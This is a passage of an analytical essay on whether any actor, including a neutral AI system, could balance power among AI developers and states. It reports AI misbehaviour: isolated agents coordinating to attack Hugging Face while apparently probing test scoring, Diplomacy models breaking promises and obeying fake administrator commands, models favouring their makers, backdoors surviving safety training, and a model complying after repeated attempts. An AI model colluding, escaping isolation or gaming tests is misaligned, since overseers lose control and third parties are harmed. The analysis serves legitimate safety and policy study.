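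By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* predicted that Chinese models' lag would grow to as much as nine months, because of these defences and tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and by Raschka's measure it was only 64 days behind the frontier, but Moonshot had probably gathered most of the training data before the announcement. The models of 2027 will be the first real test. If the lag does grow, that will mean the leaders had some control over how closely others could follow.

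### Who publishes, and when they stop

Publishers have ordinary commercial reasons for giving models away. RedMonk's analysis cites IBM, which sells consulting alongside its Granite models, and Alibaba and Google, whose open models bring customers to their clouds. Advertising pays for Google's and Meta's open models. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such business to support theirs, but open weights let them reach the many foreign customers who will not send their data to servers in China. These customers can run the models on their own machines, and so supply the chips that Chinese companies lack.

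Most of these reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. It cannot charge much for the third-best model, so it loses little by publishing it. Publishing it also pushes down the leader's prices. The same company would give up a great deal by publishing the best model in the world.

Meta is the best-known case. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in which he called open source the path forward for AI and said selling access to models was not Meta's business. By Raschka's measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind the frontier. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1, less than three points below OpenAI's best model at the time, which put Meta back near the front. In August, Meta published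 the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer, and the Hindustan Times reported Zuckerberg's call for lower American barriers to open models.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, but for several years afterward it kept its important models closed, starting with GPT-3. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's open R1 model had shaken the market, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. That August, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scores 150. By openly releasing a weaker model, a leader can take business from its cheaper rivals without helping anyone reach its own level.

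Mistral became known for its open models in 2023. In February 2024 it sold its first large model only as a service, and described it as second only to GPT-4 among models available that way. By December 2025 it was far behind the frontier, and that month it published the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows almost any use.

The Chinese record is more mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company would not switch to closed models, and it published V4 Pro without restrictions in April. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on stricter terms than K2. Alibaba gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. It kept its newest model, Qwen 4, closed even though it was not in the lead, so a company may stop publishing simply because it needs the money.

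The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the suspicion. Companies publish less as their models become more valuable, and some publish again when they fall behind. No one knows whether any of them would keep publishing while in the lead, because none has led. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and has always found a closed model in front.

This matters less than it might seem, because open-weight publishing does not depend on one company. If DeepSeek took the lead and closed its models, the new runners-up would have the same reasons to publish theirs that DeepSeek had. This resembles Inis Claude's automatic balance of power, which needs no statesman to maintain it. However, open-weight publishing does need a developer close behind the leader, with enough chips to train a good model and an investor or government willing to fund its free release.

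China's government supports open-weight releases for now. According to RedMonk's analysis, it treats open models as one means to its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. But Beijing wants Chinese developers to succeed. It has already considered limiting foreigners' access to some advanced models, and it would have a stronger reason to do so if those models were the best.

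The US government could also restrict the use of open models. Within a week of Moonshot publishing Kimi K3's weights in late July, the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies signed it within days. They included OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic was not an early signatory. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models. Even an effective ban would deny Chinese models only to companies that obey American law.

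### Spreading power and arming attackers

Defenders of open-weight models argue that they stop any company or government from deciding who may use AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with Zhipu's open model GLM. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A middle power that can run a strong open model also has less to lose when Washington withdraws access to a closed one.

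*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a Next Web article on the same event, quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot.

Software makers face a version of this problem whenever they repair a fault, because the repair often becomes public before most users have installed it. In an Epoch AI study published in October, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model refused few requests, and it complied with those after a handful of repeated attempts.

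AISI does not conclude from this that developers should stop publishing. It lists privacy, lower cost and research among the benefits, and treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the better closed models. That argument works only if defenders get and use those models. Governments also have little power over the publishers. The voluntary tests that the White House set up in June reportedly do not cover open models.

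In a contest between states, the more basic problem is that a release helps an aggressor as readily as its victim. Britain paid for soldiers to fight Louis XIV, but it would not have supplied his army as well. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta's licence prohibited this, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies too.

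Openness may also help the leader. Publishers of weights often describe how they trained the model, and better training methods give the largest gains to developers with the most computing power. If a new method makes each unit of computing power worth 10 per cent more, a developer with 100 units gains 10 and one with 60 gains 6. The leader can adopt the method within weeks and publish nothing in return. It is hard to establish how much the leading American companies have gained this way, since they do not say what they borrow. Weights below the leader's own level give it no similar gain and still push down its prices, so a rival that wanted only to hurt the leader would publish the model and keep its training methods secret.

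Nick Bostrom raised a different worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness would make it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but would also tighten the race. A developer with a wide lead can stop to test a dangerous system, but one that is only a few weeks ahead may feel that it cannot. If he is right, each developer can take less care as open releases level the contest.

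## Could a neutral AI system hold the balance?

Every candidate so far wants something from the contest, whether votes, sales, protection or better models, but an AI system might not. If engineers could build one that favoured no company or country, it might calculate without resentment or affection, as Bolingbroke asked statesmen to do.

People mean at least three things by a neutral AI. It could be a system with no goals of its own that makes predictions for anyone who asks. It could be a referee that two rivals use to check whether each is keeping an agreement, running on hardware both can inspect. Or it could be a very powerful AI that works for one country but refuses to help it dominate the others.

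### A predictor without goals

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the main advocate of the predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It would help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research on even smarter ones. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it.

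Today's language models learn by imitating human writing and then by earning rewards for answers that people like. Either step could teach a model to pursue goals that nobody chose for it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different training method. Software first rewrites the training data so that most of it records who claimed what. For example, "The company's new model is weak" becomes "the company said that its new model is weak". The predictor then estimates how likely it is that the model really is weak, given everything else in the data. These estimates would be useful to a balancer, because the leading developer has good reason to play down its strength.

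The predictor also learns only to fit a fixed set of data, and training never rewards it for what happens after somebody acts on a prediction. An AI that earned such rewards might learn to make forecasts that push people towards the rewarded outcomes.

A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a set limit. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent with the answer and 0.5 per cent without it, the odds roughly double and the logarithm is about 0.7. The guardrail would withhold the answer if its limit were 0.5 and release it if the limit were 1.

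The case for the predictor's safety is also mathematical. To cause a great disaster, the predictor would have to mislead people consistently across many answers, and very few possible predictors would do that by accident. The chance of training a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. To use invented figures, if the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured the real figures, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not a guarantee.

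Even a perfect predictor would not be a balancer, because a system without goals has no preference about whether one developer dominates. William of Orange cared very much that neither France nor Spain should dominate, though he did not care which was stronger. If the leading developer asked which rival it could ruin most easily, an honest answer would help the leader. The guardrail could withhold the answer, but only if somebody had listed domination among the harms and chosen the limit, and that person would be doing the balancer's job.

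Forecasts about a contest can also change its result. In the earlier contest of 45, 40 and 15, suppose that C always joins the side that the system expects to win. If the system forecasts a win for A, C joins A, which wins 60 to 40. If it forecasts a win for B, C joins B, which wins 55 to 45. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. The 2025 proposal would avoid this by having the system predict what would happen if it did not exist, but C would still read the forecast and could act on it. In the 2026 design, ordinary software outside the predictor chooses between such forecasts by written rules that people can audit, so in this example whoever wrote the rules would decide who won.

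### A referee that both sides can inspect

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of new models but neither would show its records to the other, they could load an AI model that both had examined onto a machine that both had inspected. Each would feed in its records, and the machine would report only whether anyone had broken the limit, then erase everything. Hardware guarantees of the kind Aarne and Petrie propose could show that the machine had run the agreed model and nothing else. The AI would have an advantage over a human inspector, who could not forget a secret after reading it, and over an ordinary program, which could not make sense of millions of untidy logs and messages.

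The answers would reveal some information. Each yes or no can halve the range of possibilities, so a side that could choose its own questions would need only seven to identify one value out of 128. The agreement would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

Inspecting the model is harder than inspecting the machine it runs on. A digital fingerprint proves that both sides have the same file, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. The two governments might therefore have to train the referee together, starting with data they both accepted. They would probably do that only if they already wanted the agreement to work. Even then, the referee could not force either side to follow its verdict.

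### Powerful AI that refuses to dominate

Besides reporting, a powerful AI could limit what its own country does with it. The second stage of Forethought's plan applies if the middle powers have failed to keep enough leverage and the United States is heading for total dominance. The middle powers would first ask the United States to pause or slow AI development. Since it might refuse, and any pause would end, they would also ask it to build its superintelligence never to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else.

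The author thinks Washington might agree, because seizing control of other countries is not an important American goal. In return, those countries would cooperate economically, leave American data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war. Middle powers with nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike would have more to bargain with. But their leverage would shrink as the United States pulled ahead, so they should start now with smaller demands. They could ask to see the specifications of the powerful models the American government uses, and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

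Patell and Guest suggest a similar idea from the American side in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026). They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting AI that could threaten the rival's survival. One of their remedies is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Developers already train models to follow these documents, with imperfect results.

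In its modest form, the clause would be a useful signal even if American officials could remove it. Outside audits, a public procedure for changing the clause, and rules on who may use a version without it would make removal more awkward. The signal could work even if it is only partly convincing. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, an even chance that the Americans would get it, and an even chance that they would then use it against the rival. The rival would put the danger at one in eight. If the clause lowers the last chance to one in four, the danger falls to one in sixteen, which might be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

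The ambitious form is a guarantee that every American AI would refuse, whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest find several problems with it. Users regularly get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. Rivals would have to check that every known model would refuse and that no secret model existed. Ordinary research can lead to weapons, so a strict refusal might block useful science. And since AI systems help to build their successors, each would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction.

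The Forethought paper raises a more basic objection. A refusal is binding only if the United States could not overcome it however hard it tried. The country would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one, change the law or send soldiers to destroy the data centres. That would mean "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI", including of political and military power. It would also be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to judge whether the AI could defeat the Americans who might turn against it, which is more like asking "who would win this civil war" than testing a machine. According to the paper, people would probably hand over control gradually in practice, with no clear moment after which they could no longer take it back.

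This seems enough reason to reject the binding version, at least until people can predict an AI's behavior much better. The modest version is worth having, but it depends on the government it is supposed to restrain. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon is unlikely to buy a model that might refuse to help fight a war.

### Do today's models take sides?

Experiments give some idea of how far current models are from neutral. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question, such as whether the story was accurate or whether the user should change how they dealt with the company. Other AI models rated how favourable each answer was. The analysis tested whether a company's models treated their own maker more favourably than expected, given how they treated other companies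 and how other models treated the same stories. A score of 1 would mean complete favouritism towards the maker, 0 none and −1 complete hostility.

| Company that made the models | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The top four results are very unlikely to be chance, and the other three are consistent with no favouritism. One story reported OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data. When asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek V4 Pro said no and called the pressure to do so "competitive panic". An AI system refereeing the dispute over distillation would have to be more impartial than this.

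At each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model was the least biased. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be becoming fairer, but that newer models may also be better at noticing tests. At least 23 answers from Claude models included a suspicion that the question was a test. The experiment could not establish whether the companies intended the bias.

The bias may depend partly on the identity a model is told it has. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company that matched whatever identity the researchers gave them, even a false one. Models told they were "Kingo", a fictional AI, favoured its fictional maker, Ramp AI. If such a system served as a referee, whoever wrote its instructions could change which developer it favoured by adding a sentence.

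Other tests found no favouritism towards a model's own developer. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI, after showing them a post that sometimes included a company's name. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate when the name was OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 per cent lower when it was Google's. Models that show favouritism when responding to bad news may not show it in forecasts, which matter more to a balancer.

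Evidence on whether models favour particular countries is less direct. Buyl and colleagues, cited by Finke and Casper, found that the political views a model expresses partly match its maker's ideology. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims about four times as often as American models did, though CAISI is an American agency. Neither result shows which side a model would take in a crisis.

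Strategy games come closer to that. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, seven players negotiate in private and can break any promise. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had various language models each play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether four of the models kept their promises, over eight games each. These models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average. They broke 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's forces. A player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily show that the models preferred neutrality.

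Small changes in the instructions altered the models' strategies. When the prompt urged them to attack, the share of orders in which Mistral-Small kept a unit in place fell from 59 to 24 per cent, and a similar model playing France won nine games in ten instead of three. Britain was willing to wait because of its geography and interests, but a few lines of text made these models less willing to wait. Most models also came to rate the other players as enemies as they gained territory, which is a bad sign in a balancer that might itself grow strong.

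In another experiment, the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win over the other players, who were all hostile to it. Honest arguments achieved little, lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and messages posing as an administrator's commands worked 31 per cent of the time. Both rivals would have reason to hide such fake commands in the records they gave to a referee.

This evidence is thin. The Diplomacy models date from 2025, their opponents were weak, and they played only France. The judge's repeated judgements of the same promises agreed just 84 per cent of the time. Above all, the game rewards winning, and Duffy and colleagues did not measure whether models joined the weaker side against the stronger. We can therefore learn little from the results about how a model would behave if people asked it to keep the others level.

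### Who controls a neutral AI?

A neutral AI would still need people to train it, computers to run on and somebody able to turn it off.

| | Predictor | Referee | AI that refuses to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would train it | A non-profit such as LawZero | Both rivals together | The leading country's developers |
| Who could switch it off | The non-profit, its donors, or whoever supplies its computers | Either rival, by leaving the agreement | Its owner, unless the refusal is binding |
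| What it could do to a leader | Warn others, or block the leader's AI if the leader installed it | Report that the leader broke the rules | Refuse to help it attack |

LawZero is more independent than any chip supplier. Fortune (2026) names the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute among its backers, and the founder of the Nike Foundation chairs its board. But an early backer, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first large funding round, so the money is not entirely separate from the contest. A more serious problem is that Beijing would have to trust LawZero too. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article for Canadian readers, promises a technology "aligned with our values and answerable to our institutions", which a Chinese official might take as a reason to stay away.

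An AI system's neutrality depends on its data as much as on its donors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could choose the predictor's starting assumptions or data so that even honest estimates would lead to harm. Rivals would therefore have to inspect how the system was trained as well as its final weights.

If the owner can switch off or retrain the AI, it stays neutral only as long as the owner wants, but if nobody can do either, mistakes can't be corrected. Patell and Guest point out that people generally want to be able to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and that a refusal built to last through every later generation would deliberately remove that ability.

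They also suggest a partial solution, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would give an outsider the power to shut the AI down, while Americans could still retrain the models. But the potential loss would have to be large enough to matter to a country that AI had made enormously rich, and an American government ready to attack a rival might also try to take the chips back.

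### Can it be strong enough and still be trusted?

Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products would judge the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini and block any that seemed too dangerous. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he planned to start from open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for frontier-scale training.

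By that account, LawZero began with about $30 million. Be Giant gives the figure as $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. The $30 million would buy 1,000 H100 chips if each costs about $30,000, leaving nothing for staff or electricity. A training run of 10^26 operations on those chips would take about eight years. Starting from open models would avoid most of that work, but they are probably about six months behind the best closed models, and a system built on open models might inherit their biases.

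Checking an action may be easier than planning it, as a bank can notice a theft without knowing how to commit one. If so, a guardrail system could be somewhat weaker than the systems it watched. But a system that advised on the whole contest among developers, including unreleased models and plans to hide them, would need to be close to the frontier.

A group of countries could pay for a neutral system. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* finds that countries outside the United States and China, with Europe prominent among them, could probably assemble enough computing power to train frontier models in the next few years. They would need far more investment to stay at the frontier. But a project of that size would no longer be an outsider, because its members would want a return on their money and the superpowers would see it as another competitor. If an AI laboratory paid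 instead, the system would depend on one of the developers it was supposed to balance.

In the earlier arithmetic, a reassuring balancer had to be stronger than the gap between the contestants but weaker than either of them. A country takes decades to outgrow that range, but an AI with a strength of 15 might reach 45 as soon as somebody gave it more chips. The contestants could not rely on its weakness for long and would have to trust its goals, which nobody knows how to check.

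Bengio proposes an AI predictor with no goals of its own. This lack of goals is the best reason to prefer a predictor to any other powerful AI, and it meets the condition that a balancer must not want to win. But a predictor that only answers questions cannot shift its support from one developer to another. Engineers would have to add a system that chooses actions, and the 2026 safety case does not cover such systems. LawZero says it is now working on them.

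### What if AI systems side with one another?

Any attempt to balance AI developers assumes that each developer's systems serve that developer. Bengio and colleagues list collusion between superintelligent systems among the dangers of building them. If rival companies' systems cooperated against people, a balance among the companies would not help. In the example with strengths of 52, 33 and 15, all 100 units would be on the same side.

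*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The case shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without orders, but not that rival companies' systems would conspire, because these agents all worked for one company and had related tasks.

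A predictor with no goals would have no reason to join such a group, so it could be a useful guard against it. But the 2026 safety case covers only one predictor and leaves open what happens when several interact. Relying on a single system everywhere is also risky because, as Finke and Casper observe, every copy of an AI has the same biases. Guards from different makers would be less likely to fail together. Rival developers might also set their systems to watch one another's. This would make an even contest more useful than a lopsided one, as long as the systems reported their findings to people.

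Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between human groups usually hold because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that agreements between people and much more capable AI agents might not hold. The balance that mattered would then be between people and machines. A neutral AI with goals could not stand outside that contest the way Britain stood outside the rivalries of continental Europe.

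## Does fast AI progress take away the safety and time a balancer needs?

Britain could stand outside those rivalries because it was an island, which gave it protection, an income of its own and time to choose a side. An outsider in AI might have one of these advantages without the others. France, for example, is hard to conquer because it has nuclear weapons, but a French company may depend on American models as much as a Belgian one does.

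### A barrier against attack

An army invading England had to gather ships in harbours, where spies could count them, and then wait for the wind. Hackers can attack without such visible preparation and can be hard to identify afterwards. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and by OpenAI's account the company took until 20 July to find that its agents were probably responsible, even though it had their records. A government attacked by a hostile state would have to choose a response without such records.

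It was one of several such incidents this year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the incidents led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for all frontier developers to slow down. None of the attacks came close to conquering anyone, and Hugging Face stayed in business.

A balancer has more to fear from an intrusion it does not notice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised it. A government that had promised to help the weaker side could then find that its own power grid or cloud computers had stopped working.

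Nuclear weapons are the closest modern equivalent of the sea. Patell and Guest point out that a country with the best AI could dominate a nuclear power only if it could reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it would accept. Suppose an outsider has 200 warheads, and the leader's AI gives it a 99 per cent chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If these outcomes are independent, two warheads get through on average, and the chance that none does is only 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per warhead, the chance that none gets through rises to 82 per cent. The outcomes may not be independent, though, since a single flaw in the command system might disable all 200 warheads together.

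Experts disagree about whether AI could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it might locate submarines and mobile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. For now, a nuclear-armed outsider is probably safe from conquest. But a threat of nuclear retaliation is not believable as a response to hacking a ministry or cancelling a software contract, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons of their own.

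### Income that the contestants cannot cut off

An outsider in AI would need an economy that could keep working if the leading developers stopped serving it, as they briefly had to do in June.

Most economies could cope without frontier models today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. If they are right, losing access to every frontier model would barely affect a country's national accounts, especially as the country could switch to open models that are about six months behind.

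The heaviest users would lose far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at public prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These researchers build the product and do not pay for it, so other workers probably value it less. But if engineers and scientists elsewhere came to depend on AI this much, a foreign government could do serious harm by withdrawing it, and an outsider would hesitate to provoke that government.

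An outsider also has to keep up with developers that grow much faster than ordinary economies. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. So far in 2026 it has grown at a rate of eight times a year, doubling every four months.

In the earlier contest, A and B have strengths of 45 and 40 and the outsider C has 15. If A and B double every year while C grows by 2 per cent, the gap between A and B exceeds C's whole strength after about 20 months. If they double every four months, this happens after a little over six months. C could grow faster by selling chips or electricity to A and B, but it would then depend on income that they could cut off.

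### How much weight does a lead require?

How long an outsider can wait depends on how quickly power grows and how far ahead the leader is. Suppose that the power of both contestants doubles every *d* months, and that the weaker one is *L* months behind, meaning that it now has the power the leader had *L* months ago. The leader has doubled *L*/*d* times since then, so the weaker side has 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the leader's power. To make the sides equal, a balancer must supply the remainder, which as a share of the leader's power is

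1 − 2^(−*L*/*d*).

If power doubles every four months, a side four months behind has half the leader's power, and the balancer must add the other half to make the two sides equal.

| Power doubles every | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 4 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |

A four-month lead is therefore a modest problem for a balancer when AI progress is slow but an enormous one when it is fast. If the lead is longer than the time it takes a developer's strength to double, the leader is more than twice as strong as its rival. To close the gap, the balancer would have to be stronger than the side it is helping.

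Delay also does more harm when power grows quickly. England declared war on France in May 1702, about 18 months after the Spanish king died. If power had doubled every 12 months, France would have become nearly three times as strong in that time. With doubling every four months, it would have become about 23 times as strong. If France's lead had not lengthened, England would still have had to add the same share of French power, but its army and treasury would have had to grow 23-fold to supply it.

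### Task horizons are not power

The best-known doubling time in AI measures the length of tasks that models can complete, not power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. It found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR, which publishes the figures, runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve relating its success to the logarithm of the time humans need.

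METR published a new version on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Under the formula, if the leader is four months ahead and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the balancer would have to add power equal to 54 per cent of the leader's. But a developer whose model can do 40-hour tasks does not have twice the money, soldiers or influence of one whose model stops at 20 hours. The longer horizon might give the developer far more than twice the power if it let the developer automate a whole job, and hardly any more if the job still needed a person at every stage.

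The time horizons are also measured on tasks that a computer can check. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did badly on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

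Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's own data support him on the size of the gap. In October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of half of all week-long tasks.

The data are less clear about speed. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that the length of the longest tasks agents complete 80 per cent of the time has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

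Computing power and revenue are somewhat better proxies for power, because a developer can trade them for other resources. The world's AI compute has doubled about every seven months, and frontier revenue has recently doubled every four. But a state's power also includes its territory, factories and armed forces, and nothing suggests that these are doubling every few months. The faster rows of the table describe what might happen if AI made up most of a country's power.

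### Why the time may be running out

AI may be starting to speed up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025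 as before.

METR is confident that the current acceleration in AI progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Staff mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

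If a developer's power grew twice as fast, a doubling time of 12 months would fall to six. To offset a four-month lead, the balancer would then have to add power equal to 37 per cent of the leader's, instead of 21 per cent. The balancer's task gets much harder if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting at four months. At the start, a rival four months behind has 53 per cent of the leader's power. After ten doublings, which take 26 months, a rival still four months behind has only 19 per cent, and the balancer would have to supply the other 81 per cent.

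Some well-informed people expect this soon. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that several forecasters shortened their estimates after METR's report. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

A rapid acceleration in AI progress could give one developer or country a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument that AGI would do this. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. On this argument, AGI systems could do most jobs, and large numbers of them would speed up research and the economy until their owner also had overwhelming military power.

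The owner's country might outgrow the rest without needing to attack anyone. An outsider's threats would then lose force, because a loss of trade that would hurt today might be trivial to an economy many times larger. Patell and Guest describe a related "power shift problem", in which a promise backed by penalties that are large today may not bind a country that AI has made far richer.

Rendall and colleagues think that a country racing for this advantage risks losing the race, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI itself. The risk of war grows when rivals cannot agree on who is ahead, because each side might enter a war thinking it would win. Such disagreement is a concern with AI because it is harder to count than planes or missiles.

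Rendall and colleagues do not think a race to superintelligence is inevitable. They see little public sign that China is trying to get there before the United States, and they worry that Americans may start a race by saying one is already under way.

### Why there may still be time

Epoch AI's index of the best public models rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, without a clear acceleration. This is compatible with METR's findings because Epoch follows whichever company has the best released model, while METR studied one company and included its unreleased models. Anthropic could have sped up while other leading companies did not, or the acceleration may appear in public data only when the newest models are released. A balancer can therefore take more reassurance from the steady trend about the recent past than about the next year.

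No company has kept the lead for long. The lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. thezvi's *AI #196* lists OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon among November's releases, so the field is still crowded.

Frequent changes in the lead are good for customers but make a balancer's job harder. If a government needed three months to approve a measure against the leading company, a different company would usually be ahead by the time it acted. These changes are also weak evidence about the contest between countries, since a Chinese developer that always stayed six months behind would never take the lead.

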